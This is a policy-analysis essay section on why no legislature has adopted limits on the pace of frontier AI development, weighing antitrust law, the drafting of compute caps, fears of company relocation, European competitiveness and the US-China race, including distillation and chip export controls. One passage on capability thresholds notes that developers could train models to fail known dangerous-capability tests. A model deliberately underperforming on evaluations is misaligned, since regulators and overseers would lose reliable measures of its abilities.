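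Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to a slower pace because racing was unsafe would be making almost the same argument.

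Regulators have also acted against companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. A regulator might well be more sympathetic to AI developers, since they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

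A company can lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run. The antitrust risk grows if the company makes its delay depend on rivals doing the same and discusses terms with them. OpenAI's proposed thresholds have no government enforcer, so they could leave companies to agree on the details among themselves. Anthropic's proposed federal law would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a statutory waiting period are not conspiring.

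Antitrust law therefore explains the shortage of voluntary agreements much better than the shortage of laws limiting pace, because a legislature can avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself. Congress could also exempt a supervised agreement, and the Defense Production Act already offers companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves. If anything, antitrust risk gives companies that want to slow down a reason to lobby for a pace limit.

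### Writing a rule that stays definite

Every legislature that considered a pace limit would have faced the same drafting problem. A law with penalties has to make clear to companies what it forbids. A compute cap does this, but the capability it allows rises as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to halve about every nine months. After three years, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24, well below what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

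A legislature could hardly amend a statute every nine months, so it would have to delegate the revisions to an agency. California's legislators did not let officials change SB 53's definitions without legislative approval, and a shrinking cap would require much more trust in officials, since each revision would make some planned training runs illegal.

Developers would also try to get around the cap with methods that the definition of training compute left out. A company might use one model to generate training data for another, or train several models separately and combine them. It could also run a finished model for longer on each question, which improves the answers without further training. A legislature could count all of this as training compute, but a definition that broad would also cover ordinary use of AI.

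Capability thresholds avoid this problem by measuring the result, but they make a model's legality depend on the test. The same model can score very differently depending on its tools, the number of attempts allowed and how skilfully the testers prompt it. Once the questions became known, developers could train models to fail them. A regulator could keep the test secret and choose the methods itself, but companies would then complain that they could not know in advance whether a planned model would be legal.

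These difficulties are real, but legislators have accepted comparable ones elsewhere. New York's RAISE bill would have banned models that posed an "unreasonable risk", a far vaguer standard than a limit on the number of operations. SB 53 already defines how to count training compute. A limit also doesn't have to be perfectly drawn, since courts enforce speed limits that are too low for some drivers and too high for others. A waiting period would be even easier to define, because an auditor would need only two dates and a rule for deciding which models count as new.

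Drafting problems can help explain why the states, Congress and the EU have all not enacted a pace limit. Constitutional limits explain this shared outcome less well because they bind the states much more tightly than Congress or the EU. Trouble with definitions would have affected all of them, including the European Parliament in 2023, when nobody had published a workable mechanism. This helps explain why the early bills contained no pace limit, but the explanation has become less convincing since researchers began publishing detailed mechanisms in the second half of 2026.

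## Competitiveness as an explanation

Even if a legislature could write a workable pace limit, it might worry that rivals would gain from it. State officials worry that AI companies will leave for another state, European leaders worry about falling further behind the United States, and American leaders worry about losing their lead to China. Politicians raised these fears at different times and against different rules, so a fear that explains a U.S. federal decision may not explain one in California or the European Union.

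### Companies leaving a state

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and the AI Alliance feared that New York would lose its place as a hub because of the RAISE Act. But as Wiener told OpenAI, a company can't escape a rule for everyone doing business in a state by moving its headquarters. To escape the rule, it would have to give up its customers there. If California, New York and Illinois all adopted such a rule, a developer earning $500 million a year nationwide, divided among the states in the same proportions as the AI market, would lose about $200 million a year by leaving those three.

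A rule about training runs inside California would be much easier to escape, because developers already train far from their offices. In 2024, before any state had a frontier AI law, xAI built its main computing cluster in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A ban on using new models for research would fall in between, since a developer would have to move its researchers as well as rent chips elsewhere.

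The fear that developers will relocate is a good reason for a state not to cap training within its borders, but a poor reason to drop a release ban, which would apply no matter where the developer trained the model. Yet opponents raised this fear against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which contained release bans but no training caps.

There is little sign that the enacted laws drove companies away. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, and no leading developer is known to have left a state, or withheld a model from one, because of a frontier AI law. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and pupils' gender identity.

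A closer case comes from the EU, where Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming models that handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. But its main dispute with regulators was over training on people's posts. That same month, it released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with more than 10^25 operations, in the EU. The EU's duties for such models would not apply for another year, so the release is only weak evidence that Meta didn't mind them.

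None of this shows how companies would react to a pace limit. Complying with SB 53 costs a large developer little, and a company that stayed in California despite a disclosure duty might still leave to avoid a compute cap.

### Europe falling behind America

Macron had warned in December 2023 that the EU risked regulating technologies it would no longer invent. This concern became the basis of a growth programme only after the AI Act was law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness to the Commission. He called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year and noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. He also criticised the burden of the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act. The Act had entered into force the month before, so his report cannot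 have shaped it.

The concern with competitiveness was even clearer at the Paris summit in February 2025. France changed the name from the AI *Safety* Summit, which Britain had used in 2023, to the AI *Action* Summit, and used the event to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France. Von der Leyen presented a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In the same week, the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. By November 2026 von der Leyen was planning seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua, and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological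 sovereignty.

A compute cap would conflict with this programme. At their rated speed, 100,000 A100 chips from the early 2020s would reach 10^26 operations in just over five weeks, and newer chips are several times faster. An EU cap at that level would stop European companies from using the gigafactories to train the very large models the EU is building them for.

In 2023, however, a cap would have hurt mainly American companies. No European developer was close to 10^26 operations, and a politician who cared only about catching up might have liked a ban on selling models that Mistral could not afford to match. The ban would also have hurt European businesses that wanted the best American models, and strained relations with Washington. The growth agenda therefore better explains why EU leaders would resist a cap now than why nobody proposed one during the negotiations.

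Concern about competitiveness hasn't led European leaders to attack the duties on frontier models. In September 2025 Draghi asked the EU to pause the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but he said that the codes of practice had helped clarify developers' responsibilities. The digital omnibus later delayed the high-risk rules and left the frontier-model duties in Article 55 unchanged. European leaders seem to think that safety minimums for a few mostly foreign developers cost little, and to worry more about rules that burden their own manufacturers.

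### America losing its lead to China

American leaders have cited China as a reason not to slow down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first pacing essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

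Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also stressed staying ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports both remarks. The worry is bipartisan. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

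How much a slowdown would matter depends on the size of the American lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put it at "only six to nine months" in June (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Independent measurements roughly agree, though Sacks had a political reason to make the lead sound small. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Ahmed (2026) suggested in late November that the gap could widen to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

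Other figures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These percentages compare test scores, and when models are near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of progress. CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public exam in graduate-level science, but 44% and 78% on its own unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind.

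Eight months is therefore a fair working figure for general ability, although the gap varies by task. The British and American testing institutes found a large gap in hacking when they examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exercises, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Yet the British institute had also found this gap narrowing. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months this year, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

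All these estimates compare released models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, so their real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are doing the same.

### How quickly a follower could catch up

How long a lead of this size would last under a pace limit depends on how much the follower also slows. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, measured in months of progress at the speed before any limit, when a cap halves its speed. After *t* months the leader has reached 8 + *t*/2 and a follower at full speed has reached *t*, so the follower catches up after 16 months. If the follower depends on the leader's work and slows to three quarters of full speed, it reaches 3*t*/4 and needs 32 months. A follower that slows as much as the leader never catches up.

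| Follower's speed | Lead left after 12 months | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 5 months | 32 months |
| Half | 8 months | Never |

The figures are illustrative, but they show why the length and strictness of a limit matter. If China kept going at full speed, the two-month delay that the AI Futures Project expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead, and the one-year delay it expects from a 15% cap on capabilities research would use up all of it. The claim that any slowdown would let China win the race is therefore exaggerated, though it may be true of a strict cap lasting several years.

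The compute gap is somewhat more reassuring. Parrack estimates that America has nine times China's AI compute. If companies in both countries devote 64% of their compute to making models more capable, American companies could cut that share to 15% and still have about twice as much compute for this work as their Chinese rivals. That advantage would be spread over several companies that don't share their results, so it wouldn't guarantee a lead.

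### Whether China would slow down too

Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic limit on pace would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. These companies learn from American models mainly by distillation, training their own models on the American models' answers, which lets them skip much of the expensive experimentation.

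There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. He also relays a White House statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). CNAS (2026), a security think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

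But Chinese companies do a lot of their own research. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, an influential model released in January 2025, mainly to a change in its training method, and concludes that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including the talent of Chinese engineers and the risk of spies and hackers inside American companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

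In the example, these critics are saying that the follower would run somewhere between half speed and full speed, but nobody has measured where. *America First*, an essay that favours slowing American models alone, says its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. Until someone does, three quarters of full speed is as defensible a guess as 90%, and at 90% the follower would catch up in 20 months.

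A follower that relied on distillation would also slow down as it caught up, because there would be less left to copy, and it could hardly overtake the leader by imitation. But a spy who copied the leader's model weights would erase the lead at once, no matter how fast either side had been moving.

A limit's effect on competitiveness also depends on its design. Amodei's waiting period would let a company sell a new model before its own researchers could use it. In the meantime, a Chinese laboratory could use the model for its research through a disguised account. The proposed rule would forbid this, but an American regulator could hardly enforce it in China. Delaying the sale as well would solve the problem, but companies would lose the revenue that makes a waiting period tolerable to them.

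Unlike a compute cap, a release ban lets a developer continue most of its research while keeping a dangerous model from customers, and so from anyone who would distill it. *America First* similarly argues that public releases can be slowed without slowing internal work as much. Fear of losing to China is therefore a much better reason to reject caps than to reject release bans.

### The limit America put on its rivals

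The American government has already used law to slow the growth of AI capability in China. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips there and has restricted exports of the machines used to make them. A customer in Shanghai can buy as many Nvidia chips as it likes if their performance is below a set threshold, but needs the Commerce Department's permission to buy more powerful ones.

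Chip export controls are a looser restraint than a compute cap, since a Chinese developer may perform as many operations as its chips allow. It can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy Chinese ones. Even so, the controls seem to have had a considerable effect. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and has long wanted stricter controls, argues that those laboratories have world-class talent but are limited by a shortage of compute. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China better chips could reduce the advantage to about twice as much.

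The government has not applied the controls consistently. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that more advanced chips need a licence whenever the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

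Few of those chips had arrived by the summer. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By then, China's wish to buy domestic chips was also holding back sales.

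The export controls on chips weaken some common objections to pace limits. American officials were willing to restrain capability growth before anyone had proved that a particular model was dangerous, and they evidently didn't think technology moves too fast for a government to restrain. They accepted a crude technical threshold, revised it as chips changed, and imposed large losses on Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the country.

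But controlling exports is politically and legally easier than capping domestic research. Congress had already given the executive the power to restrict exports, and the Chinese companies that lose most have no vote in American elections. Export controls were also meant to preserve an American lead, which a domestic cap would shrink. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did act against an American developer when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order restricted who could use finished models but left Anthropic free to build better ones.

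Export controls could nonetheless make a domestic limit safer. If they held the follower in the example to half speed, the leader could also run at half speed indefinitely and keep its eight-month lead. McGuire argues similarly that a bigger lead would allow time to regulate, and that while China is close behind, rules that materially narrowed the gap would be "extremely difficult politically, and potentially unwise". Amodei's September essay likewise combined slower development with a request that Washington stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

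The third step of Amodei's plan is a global agreement to slow down, but China may be less willing to join one with a government that is restricting its access to chips. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and the Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain their country.

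### Sincere fear or convenient argument

Politicians may sincerely fear China and still cite that fear to oppose rules that barely affect the race. Astral Codex Ten estimates that laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the audits and chip tracking likely to come next might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to roughly 9.8-fold. The estimate is rough and relies partly on conversations with lab staff, but even if the true cost were five times higher, the laws would reduce the lead far less than large chip sales would.

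Lobbyists invoked China even against these mild laws. Lawfare quotes the head of a technology trade group who called a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". Sacks warned in June that "every month counts", and a month later he argued that Kimi K3 showed the danger of regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Astral Codex Ten says he had also worked to loosen the chip export controls. If every month counts, selling chips to China should be a greater worry than a published safety plan, though Sacks could reply, perhaps sincerely, that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. At least some opponents seem to use China to justify a dislike of regulation they would have had anyway.

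The same suspicion is harder to hold about McGuire, who wants safety rules quickly and still thinks the gap with China constrains them. Schumer's warning suggests that the fear extends well beyond people who oppose regulation. A strict cap, unlike a disclosure duty, could also end America's lead. The fear is therefore a credible reason for federal politicians to reject caps, and Trump and Johnson have given it as their reason since September 2026. It explains less about Congress's choice between kinds of rule, because *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Congress too divided to pass any AI regulation.

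Competitiveness is a weak explanation for the state laws. Newsom's veto message named no rival, Hochul's stated reason was to match California, and Illinois added an audit despite federal pressure. Members of Congress, trade groups and White House advisers brought up China far more often than the governors and sponsors who decided what the laws would say. State lawmakers may have accepted the argument without repeating it, but a sponsor who feared China would have had good reason to say so when assuring opponents that the bill was moderate.

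If this fear is the real obstacle, resistance to a pace limit should weaken when the American lead grows or when China accepts a comparable limit. McGuire's position implies that it would. Trump set no such condition in his remarks in Ireland, and he treated the existing lead as something to keep rather than as a chance to slow down.
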